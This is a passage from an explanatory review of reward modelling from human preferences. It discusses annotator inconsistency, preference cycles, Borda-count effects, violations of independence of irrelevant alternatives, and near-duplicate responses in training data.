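The 18.6% figure may also be too high, because it may combine the results of two opposite filters. In simulated votes with five annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when only the less variable half voted, and 11 flipped when only the more variable half did. The total of 28 would be about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the figure does combine them, removing the more variable annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the labels depend on whose votes count, but this doesn't show that the people removed were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues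 leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Asking annotators again

A cleaner test is to show people the same two responses again and hide their earlier choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. In the main study, 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored details about the person. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later.

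They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They preferred it again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

If all the annotators' changes were random slips, Birnbaum's formula gives an error rate of about 20% for each judgment, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. It gives about 9% for the people who chose between gambles and changed their answers 16% of the time, so annotators may be about twice as error-prone.

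However, this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Some people may really have changed their minds in three days, and switching to "about the same" seems to count as a change too. With only 75 judgments, the true rate of agreement could easily be between 57% and 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

A reward model may be able to predict more than 74% of these choices, even though the retest rate is 74%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences as approaching the retest rate. But two noisy answers to the same question agree with each other less often than either agrees with the real preference. If random slips explain the 74%, each answer matches the real preference about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the real preference would match about 85% of the labels.

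Professionals change their scores too. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had translators mark the errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score each translation out of 100, with some translations included twice. In the main experiment, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 8 to 14 points on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. Scores from two different translators differed by 17 to 20 points. In a smaller trial with other translators, repeated scores differed by less than 6 points. Changes near Ghafouri and colleagues' threshold of 15 points seem fairly ordinary, even among professionals.

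Judgments of how similar two responses are look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then later rated some of the pairs again in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But swapping the order doesn't change how similar two responses are, so this is little evidence of whether people favour the response they read first when they judge which is better.

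### Would annotators notice a changed answer?

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their answers were changed. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each of them to choose between the responses in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After 10 of the choices, a new page showed one of the two responses and asked them to explain why they had picked it. In four of these cases, it was the response they had rejected, shown under a heading that said they had selected it.

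People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed by this measure. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant, given two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

This could mean that people had no real preference, or just that they had forgotten the text. Someone can correctly judge which of two paragraphs is better and not recognise either a moment later. To notice a swap, people had to remember what they had chosen, because the page showed only one response and didn't say whether it had been A or B. The responses were up to 500 characters long (roughly 80 words), and some pairs may have been very similar, since Wu required only about a tenth of the text to differ.

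The explanations that people wrote give some idea of what happened:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 |

The 69 explanations that fit the original choice are evidence that people did have a preference. These participants seem to have remembered why they chose a response without checking that it was the one in front of them. The 42 that fit the swapped response are harder to interpret, because either a weak preference or a weak memory could produce them. AI models did most of the sorting, though Wu says all the initial classifications were checked by hand.

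About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any at the time. People doing paid online work may not bother to report what looks like a glitch.

A study could better separate memory from preference by showing people both responses again, without saying which one they had picked, and asking them to choose again. People with stable preferences and poor memories would mostly choose the same response. Wu did not do this, and lists repeated testing as future work. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. An ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the original choice before the swap.

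### What annotators read

Choices can also be unreliable because people don't read everything they judge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how 300 people read pairs of responses from the same Anthropic dataset while choosing between them. The researchers blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over it to read it, and recorded where the mouse went. Each person judged 10 of the 1,000 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

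People skipped more as they got further into a response, especially if they went on to reject it. On average, they skipped 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. They often seem to have made up their minds partway through. This is roughly what one would expect from someone who stops reading once the likely benefit no longer seems worth the effort.

People reread something in 54% of cases. They reread the response they chose 38% of the time and the one they rejected 25% of the time. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check. If so, people were more likely to check that their chosen response was good than that the other was bad.

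The annotators did not agree very much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. For choices that split evenly between two options, this means two people agree about 63% of the time. People who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The theories in which evidence builds up to a threshold predict something similar for close choices.

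People read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%), so there is no sign that skimming caused the disagreements. But agreement is a poor test of whether skimming does harm, because two people who both stop before a false claim in the last sentence may agree and both be wrong. The study couldn't detect such mistakes because it had no independent standard of which response was better. The blurred text may also have caused some of the skipping, because it slowed reading, as several people in a pilot study complained.

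### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

A model that gives each response a single score can still be right even if people change their answers or read carelessly, because random errors can average out. The cycle sum, which should be zero if scores explain the choices, tests the model more directly. Xing applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one.

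Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models. He dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 of the remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing found the scores that came closest to the observed log odds and measured how much they failed to explain. This unexplained part, the cyclic share, was 4.2% of the total squared log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. To see how much of this could be chance, he fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes. Every true cycle sum was zero in these simulations, but the cyclic share still averaged 2.5%. It was at least as high as the real figure in about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

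The result depends somewhat on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when he also included pairs with fewer votes. He suggests that ties dilute the signal. That may be right, but dropping them discards almost a third of the votes, many from people who may have thought the answers equally good. With ties excluded, the result held when he required 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). No single loop stood out, so the evidence comes from all of them together.

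Even if the cycles are real, they hardly affect predictions. Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After a rough correction for chance, the loss is about 0.0013 bits, which is about what a forecaster loses by giving a 50% chance to something that happens 52% of the time.

The cycles can also arise when no one is inconsistent, because the votes combine many people and many questions. Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 on coding questions and equal scores on small talk, each kind of question gets half the votes, and every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model. Overall, A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. Mixing the two kinds of question is enough to make the log odds around the loop sum to about 0.14 instead of 0.

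Xing accepts that this kind of mixing could explain his result. A reward model scores each response to a particular prompt rather than whole models, so the Arena votes can show that one score per model isn't quite enough, but they can't show that one score per response would fail.

### The missing decoy experiment

No published experiment seems to have added a decoy to a set of AI responses and asked people to choose among them. The closest is Zouhar and colleagues' study of translations. They showed people up to four translations at once and varied which ones appeared together, so they could check whether a translation's score depended on the others shown with it.

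A translation scored slightly lower, by about half a point out of 100, when a stronger one was on the screen. The drop ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on how many translations there were and how the researchers measured the strength of the others. For comparison, the average scores of the best and worst translation systems were almost 19 points apart when translators saw three translations at a time. Having similar translations nearby had an even smaller effect, which was not always in the same direction.

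This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test IIA. The translators gave scores rather than choosing, and they first had to mark the errors in each translation, which probably made them judge each one more on its own merits. None of the neighbours was a deliberately worse copy of another translation. And if a strong neighbour lowers the scores of two translations by half a point each, the difference between them stays the same.

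Scores changed more when Zouhar and colleagues showed translations together rather than one at a time. Human translations averaged 75.5 when shown alone, slightly below Claude 4's 76.1. When three translations were shown together, the human ones averaged 81.3 and Claude 4's averaged 78.9. The reversal could be chance, or comparing translations may have helped people see what was good about the human ones.

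Researchers have run closer tests on AI systems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test of whether Llama 3 models reverse their preference between responses A and B when the third response shown is D instead of C. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), an AI model sorted text into categories, and every kind of added option changed the odds between the correct category and its main rival. An option similar to the rival took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts, but there was no attraction effect. These results may not apply to people, particularly since the AI models that chose between job candidates did show an attraction effect.

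In a simple experiment with people, one group would choose between responses A and B, and another would choose among A, B and a copy of B with the ending cut off. A higher share for B in the second group would violate regularity. If B received about half the choices, each group would need roughly 1,600 people, making one choice each, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points.

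## Are the people inconsistent, or do they only differ from one another?

Preference data usually pool the choices of many annotators, and a reward model gives each response a single score for all of them. Pooled choices that look incoherent may therefore come from people who are each coherent but want different things. Developers can improve the data by correcting slips, but if they treat a minority's taste as a slip, they erase a real preference.

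### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom with an example about recordings of Beethoven and Debussy. Economists later retold it with buses. Suppose 100 commuters can drive or take a red bus, and half choose each. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The commuters have these rankings:

| Number of commuters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
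|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
| 25 | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
| 25 | Red bus | Blue bus | Car |
| 25 | Blue bus | Red bus | Car |

Now 50 people drive and 25 take each bus, so the odds of the car against the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The pool violates IIA, as the pet lovers did, even though each commuter takes their favourite available option.

The same thing happens if the commuters waver. Suppose half of them are nine times as likely to choose the car as a given bus, the other half are nine times as likely to choose a given bus as the car, and nobody cares about colour. Each person follows the logit model exactly. When only the car and the red bus are available, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second drive, which averages to 50%. When the blue bus is added, 82% of the first group and 5% of the second drive, so the car gets 44% and each bus gets 28%. The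 odds of the car against the red bus have risen from even to about 1.5 to 1, so the commuters as a group don't follow the logit model.

### Three annotators in a circle

Pooling can break transitivity too, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three annotators compare a brief, a thorough and a reassuring answer to a medical question:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
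|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Thorough | Reassuring |
| Ben | Thorough | Reassuring | Brief |
| Chloe | Reassuring | Brief | Thorough |

Ana and Chloe prefer the brief answer to the thorough one. Ana and Ben prefer the thorough answer to the reassuring one. Ben and Chloe prefer the reassuring answer to the brief one. Each of the three annotators has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

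Each majority is two-thirds, as it was for the adviser who kept changing her favourite meeting place, so again no set of scores fits them. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell whether three people disagree or one person keeps changing her mind.

Not every disagreement produces a cycle. Suppose the answers differ only in length, and each annotator likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle in this case, however much the annotators' ideals differ. Cycles require people to differ in more than one way, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do.

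### When can a score match the majority?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require a reward model only to score A above B whenever more than half of the annotators prefer A, which is easier than matching percentages. They prove that, if there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

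If every response has a score and the higher score always wins, there can be no cycle, since scores can't go round in a circle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, the responses can be scored. Moving from any response to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, must eventually lead to a response that nothing beats. That response gets the top score, and repeating the process without it scores the rest in descending order. Checking sets of three is enough to rule out longer cycles too. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which makes a cycle of A, B and C, or A beats C, which makes a cycle of A, C and D.

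This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model's, since majorities can be transitive even when no scores reproduce the percentages.

How often do cycles occur? With three responses, there are six possible rankings, and Liu, Long and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. With n responses and at least three annotators, they prove that the probability of a cycle is at least

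1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

Suppose three annotators rank the same responses, and every ranking is equally likely. For any three responses, whatever ranking the first annotator gives, 2 of the 36 combinations of the other two annotators' rankings produce a cycle in the majority preference, a chance of 1 in 18. But 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate sets of three, and the chance that none of these sets has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle among all 300 responses is even smaller, because sets that overlap these can also have cycles.

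The proof assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking, drawn independently of the others from a specified distribution. In the simpler version of the theorem, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a strength, and each annotator's ranking is built from the top down by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its strength. The strengths must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

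These assumptions make the result less damaging to reward models than it first seems. If rankings arise in this way, the share of the population that prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the total strength of A and B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's majority preferences have no cycle, and one score per response represents the shares exactly. The cycles appear because a few annotators are a poor sample of the population. If A is twice as strong as B, two-thirds of the population prefer A, but a panel of three will have a majority for B 26% of the time. For a fixed set of responses with different strengths, large enough panels would remove the cycles.

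A cycle survives in a large population only if groups of people have patterned tastes, such as when a third agree with Ana, a third with Ben and a third with Chloe. The theorem doesn't show how common such patterns are among annotators, but Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data.

Some cycles are also harmless. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. No score can match every majority, but a score can still rank the fourth response first, which matters most when a language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. Under the same assumptions about rankings, though, an overall winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When there is no overall winner,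 a majority prefers some other response to the one with the top score.

### What one score learns from different tastes

When a single annotator obeys Luce's rule, the score has a clear meaning. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated 32,768 comparisons by such an annotator and trained a reward model that closely recovered the annotator's preferences. They warn that the method could have trouble with annotators whose views differ.

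Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in that case, the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, provided annotators compare every pair equally often. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule. It arises because, at the lowest loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

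*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five people like blue best, and blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. But red has the most wins in total, because everyone prefers it to green. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.5 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0 for green. They predict that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but only 40% do.

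Choosing red isn't necessarily a mistake, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a failure to respect the majority. Red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people like blue least. If those two strongly dislike blue and the other three only slightly prefer it to red, red may well be the better answer to give everyone. If the three care a lot and the two hardly mind, blue is better. Comparisons don't record how much people care, so the Borda count can't be relied on to pick the better answer either.

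The result's dependence on green is harder to defend. If the dataset contained only red and blue, blue would come first. Adding comparisons with green puts red first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, and nobody has seen three colours at once. Voting theorists also call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but their condition differs from the one about menus because it concerns which responses are in the dataset rather than which ones a person sees together. It can therefore fail even when all the data are pairs.

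The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. If annotators compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare either with green, blue comes first again. So when tastes differ, developers partly decide which taste the result favors by choosing which responses to compare.

### When does training respect the majority?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by the five researchers who proved the theorem about cycles, is more optimistic. In it, they argue that training on human preferences works so well, even though it can overrule majorities, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison.

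Suppose exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Each pair's win rate is then 0% or 100%. If the verdicts are consistent with a ranking of n responses, the top response has n − 1 wins, the next n − 2, and so on down to 0. Ranking by total wins therefore gives the same order as the verdicts. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard training recovers this ranking whenever there is one. Standard training also ranks a response first if it beats all the others, even if there are cycles among the rest.

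But "majority" here means the verdict of the one person who judged that pair. Suppose a different person, drawn at random from the population in the colour example, judges each pair of colours. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the verdicts form a cycle and the three colours get equal scores. So although the training follows the labels faithfully, it favours the population's majority choice only about a third of the time.

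In the proof, each response also has its own score, learned only from its own comparisons, but a real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. If the question about colours came up thousands of times in slightly different words, with one label each time, the model would in effect average the labels and return to the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels.

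As a remedy, they suggest that developers who do collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. But a majority of 51% now counts as much as one of 99%, so the scores no longer reflect how divided people were. And if the majorities form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's do, voting can't remove it.

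### Noise to remove or signal to model?

Researchers who find cycles in preference data disagree about what to do with them. One approach is to clean the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and used 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. They expect cycles mostly where two answers are nearly tied, where a subjective question has several good answers, or where groups of annotators disagree. To deal with contradictory labels, they trained a "gold" reward model on labels that people had carefully checked. They then kept labels that agreed with both this model and a second AI judgment, and experimented with reversing the discarded ones.

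When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. In an experiment on an earlier version of the data, the average benchmark score was 72 with unfiltered data, 79 with filtered data, and 83 with the reversed labels added. Filtering without the human-checked labels gave a score of only 74.

This is strong evidence that many labels in public datasets are wrong, but weaker evidence that the cycles are noise. A gold model that gives each response one score can't represent a cycle, so a filter that keeps only labels agreeing with it will remove every cycle, real or not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put all the comparisons originally labelled by people into an earlier, smaller stage. The large-scale filter therefore mostly corrected labels made by AI models, which have little to do with differences between people. The people who checked labels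 followed guidelines written for each comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that not every discarded label was wrong.

The case for noise is stronger when answers can be checked. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had AI judges compare ten answers to each question, two at a time. GPT-4o, now an old model, produced at least one cycle on 64% of the programming questions and 38% of the maths questions. The researchers also combined the comparisons of three small models to pick the best answer. Deleting the weakest comparisons in each cycle raised the average score across five benchmarks from 54.9 to 56.1.

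Differences in taste between people can't explain GPT-4o's cycles, because it was the only judge. But a cycle need not involve a serious error. If five of ten programs work equally well, a judge forced to pick between them may choose almost at random, and cycles among the five do no harm. The experiment supports removing cycles from one judge's verdicts on factual questions, but it doesn't show whether to remove them from a thousand people's opinions about tone.

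By contrast, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cycles as part of what people want. Its model adds a second term to the difference in scores to represent cycles. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the best of several answers, the model scored 57.6% with a small language model, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative. With a larger language model, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the Bradley–Terry model.

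These gains are small, and other changes to the larger model's design moved its score by up to about one point in either direction. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model predicts cycles in people's choices. Huang and colleagues did test cycles directly, but they constructed them from ratings of the same answers on several qualities. The model learned these cycles almost perfectly, which shows that it can represent them but doesn't show that annotators produce them. The researchers also found that the term meant for cycles may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to cycles.

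Neither side has checked whether the cycles in its data reappear when the same people judge the same responses again. The most direct evidence from human votes is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, which found a cyclic part so small that it hardly affected predictions. Removing contradictions seems sensible for factual questions. For questions of taste, it is too early either to treat contradictions as mistakes or to build a model around them.

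### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test is to ask the same annotators the same question twice. Suppose 60% of choices favour response A over response B. Perhaps 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or perhaps everyone chooses A 60% of the time. The totals are identical, but the repeated answers are not:

| | People differ but never waver | Everyone wavers in the same way |
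|---|---|---|
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |

Real annotators will usually fall between these two extremes. If they repeat their own answer 76% of the time, halfway between 52% and 100%, then stable differences between people account for half of the variation in the choices. The translators studied by Zouhar and colleagues showed both kinds of variation. Their scores differed more from each other's than from their own earlier ones, but much of the apparent disagreement between them came from each translator's own inconsistency.

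Finding the source of a cycle requires having the same annotator judge all three pairs, preferably twice in one session with other questions in between. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each give transitive answers both times, and the cycle would appear only when their answers were combined. If the cycle came from individuals instead, some of them would give cyclic answers both times. Cycles caused by random slips would mostly disappear the second time. The few repeated answers in PRISM can't settle this, because they are repeated scores rather than comparisons of all three pairs.

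Asking people the same question again can't show that a stable answer reflects a real preference. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading it will be perfectly consistent, like Birnbaum's two students who chose the worse gamble every time.

Checking regularity can reveal inconsistency without asking anyone twice, because people who differ only in their tastes can't violate it as a group. Suppose 50% of people choose B over A, and 55% of another randomly chosen group choose B when they also see a damaged copy of B. If the rise is larger than chance would explain, at least one person in twenty must choose B only when the copy is there.

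Such people may have learned something about B from the copy or read more carefully because of it, so they need not be foolish. But differences in taste would no longer be enough to explain the choices. A pool that satisfies regularity could still include people whose choices are affected by the copy, because it may attract some to B and put others off it, and the two effects can cancel out. Showing both menus to the same annotators several times would reveal whether this was happening.

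## What goes wrong when people choose among more than two responses?

People with different tastes can violate IIA as a group even if each of them chooses sensibly, as the commuters did when a blue bus joined the red one. This does limited harm when annotators compare two responses at a time. When they choose from three or more, it can lead a reward model to give its highest score to a response that most people like less than another.

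### How the minority's response wins

In the pet example from Xu and colleagues, "dog", "cat" and "feline" get 50%, 25% and 25% of the choices. A logit model fits these shares perfectly if "dog" scores ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the other two. The model then predicts that 67% of people would choose "dog" over "cat" if those were the only options, but 50% would.

This only breaks a tie, but the same thing can overturn a majority. Suppose 60% of people like two equivalent responses, A1 and A2, and 40% like a third, B. The majority choose between A1 and A2 at random, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. In a logit model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, so

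r(B) − r(A1) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people would choose A1 over it. If annotators had compared A1 with B directly, A1's score would have been higher than B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Nobody in this example makes a mistake, and the choices obey regularity. The error comes from assuming IIA. If B gets 40% of the choices against A1 alone, a logit model predicts that it will get only 25% when A2 is added. B still gets 40%, because adding A2 doesn't change the choices of people who prefer B, so fitting the model to these choices raises its estimate of how good B is.

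Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on whether annotators pick only the best response or rank them all. If they pick only the best, developers can record a win for it over each of the others. Out of 100 annotators, the 40 who pick B then give it 80 wins over A1 and A2, while the 60 who pick A1 or A2 give them only 60 wins over B, so B still comes out ahead. If the annotators rank all three responses, the 60 in the majority put both A1 and A2 above B, which gives A1 and A2 120 wins over B, against B's 80 over them.

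The table shows what each method predicts for a direct choice between A1 and B, where the true figure is 60%.

| What annotators do | How developers fit the scores | Predicted share choosing A1 over B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare A1 with B | Bradley–Terry model | 60% |
| Pick the best of three | Logit model | 43% |
| Pick the best of three | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 43% |
| Rank all three | Plackett–Luce model | 67% |
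| Rank all three | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 60% |

The problem comes from asking people only for their favourite, not from offering three responses. A favourite doesn't show that the majority prefer both A1 and A2 to B.

### How large does a majority have to be?

In practice, the mix of responses varies from menu to menu. Xu and colleagues model this by supposing that a language model writes each response independently. A fraction ζ of its responses are of the kind the majority likes, and the rest are of the kind the minority likes. Each person picks at random among the responses of the kind they like, and the reward model gives one score to each kind. Suppose the majority makes up a fraction p of the population and each menu has k responses, where k is at least 3. Their Proposition 4 states that, with enough data, the trained language model will produce only the minority's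 kind if p is less than

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

A menu with only one kind of response can't show which kind people prefer, so only mixed menus matter. F(ζ) is the average share of places that the majority's kind takes up on mixed menus. If both kinds had the same score, then under the logit model each kind's share of the choices would on average equal its share of the places. The majority's kind therefore gets the higher score only if its share of the choices, p, is greater than F(ζ).

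On a menu of two, a mixed menu always has one response of each kind, so F is 1/2 and any majority wins. On larger menus, the threshold depends on ζ:

| Responses per menu | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.8 | ζ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 73% |

If 80% of the language model's responses are of the majority's kind, a 60% majority ties exactly on menus of three and loses on menus of four. As this share, ζ, approaches 1, the threshold a majority must exceed to win approaches (k − 1)/k, because nearly every mixed menu then has only one response of the minority's kind. So with menus of four, even a majority of almost 75% can lose.

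The better a language model already is at giving the majority what it likes, the larger the majority has to be to keep it that way. This problem disappears when ζ is 0.5, and below 0.5 the error helps the majority, so the effect could reverse from one round of training to the next. Once a model has learned to produce mostly the kind of response the minority prefers, that kind will fill most of the places on new menus, and the majority will win.

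The proposition makes the outcome look more extreme than it would usually be, because it lets the penalty on drifting from the starting model fade as the data grow. Even a tiny difference in scores then eventually determines which kind of response the model gives. With a 60% majority, menus of four and ζ at 0.8, responses of the minority's kind score about 0.30 higher. This shifts the model in the wrong direction whatever the penalty strength τ, but if τ stays at 1, the share of responses of the majority's kind falls only from 80% to 75%. If τ is 0.1, it falls to 17%.

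The model also makes very simple assumptions about people, but the result doesn't require them to be indifferent between responses of the same kind. The shares would be the same if half of the majority preferred A1 to A2 and the other half preferred A2 to A1.

### A test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues checked whether an ordinary reward model makes this mistake. They collected answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, from GPT-3.5, which usually gave short answers, and GPT-4, which added some background. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, asking it to choose from each menu as someone who wanted a concise answer (30% of the time) or as someone trying to learn more (70%). The simulated annotators picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the menu had two answers or four.

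The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and another on 800 menus of four, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, the same as always picking GPT-4's answer would. The model trained on menus of four got fewer than half right, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

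This is what the theory predicts. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of the options on the larger menus but were chosen only 70% of the time. Each GPT-4 answer was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single answer from GPT-3.5.

The experiment shows that the error still occurs in a real neural network, which could in principle have learned something more complicated than one score for each kind of answer. It doesn't show how often the error occurs in practice. Xu and colleagues present results for only one question, though they report that others gave similar results, and the AI systems date from 2023. They also created the conditions for the failure by giving the simulated annotators two distinct tastes and making three of the four answers the same kind. Real annotators might have disagreed about which GPT-4 answer was best, or noticed a mistake in one of them.

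### Ideas with many phrasings

Some training methods have a related problem even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, the model should express the first idea 60% of the time. The method uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its score, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons with another response should be 1.5 times as likely as that response.

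But this ratio applies to individual responses, not ideas. Suppose there are 10 ways to express the popular idea and 100 ways to express the other. If each wording of the popular idea is 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, the odds of the popular idea are 10 × 1.5 to 100, or 15 to 100, so the language model expresses it only 13% of the time. With 1,000 ways to express the other idea, this falls to 1.5%.

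Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which also compares the probabilities of whole responses, fails in the same way. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are far more possible thousand-word answers than ten-word ones. They did not test this prediction on real text.

Standard training and DPO avoid this particular problem. Their scores depend on how much training raised a response's probability relative to the starting model, rather than on the probability itself. If an idea has 100 phrasings, the starting model already divides the idea's probability among them, so the number of phrasings cancels out.

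### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Duplicates can also affect standard training on pairs of responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of one response to a dataset can substantially change the fitted scores, even if the data reflect everyone's preferences perfectly.

For example, suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one focused on romance, one on art and one on food. Of them, 55% prefer romance to art, 60% prefer romance to food, and 68% prefer art to food. Someone then adds a second food description that is almost identical to the first, so people split evenly between the two. The table shows how many times each description wins if 100 people compare every pair.

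| Description | Wins with one food description | Wins with two food descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 115 | 175 |
| Art | 113 | 181 |
| Food | 72 | 122 |
| Second food description | – | 122 |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks these descriptions by total wins, so romance comes first in the smaller dataset and art in the larger one. Art does better against food than romance does, and the larger dataset counts food twice. The duplicate changes the ranking because people's tastes differ. If a single score per description had explained the original choices, the duplicate would have made no difference.

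In the earlier example of votes on red, blue and green, green acts like a slightly worse copy of red. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained language models on simulated versions of those votes, adding green switched the standard method from almost always choosing blue to almost always choosing red. A method based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries chose blue nearly every time, with or without green.

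Procaccia and colleagues propose keeping the standard method but giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They treat each possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

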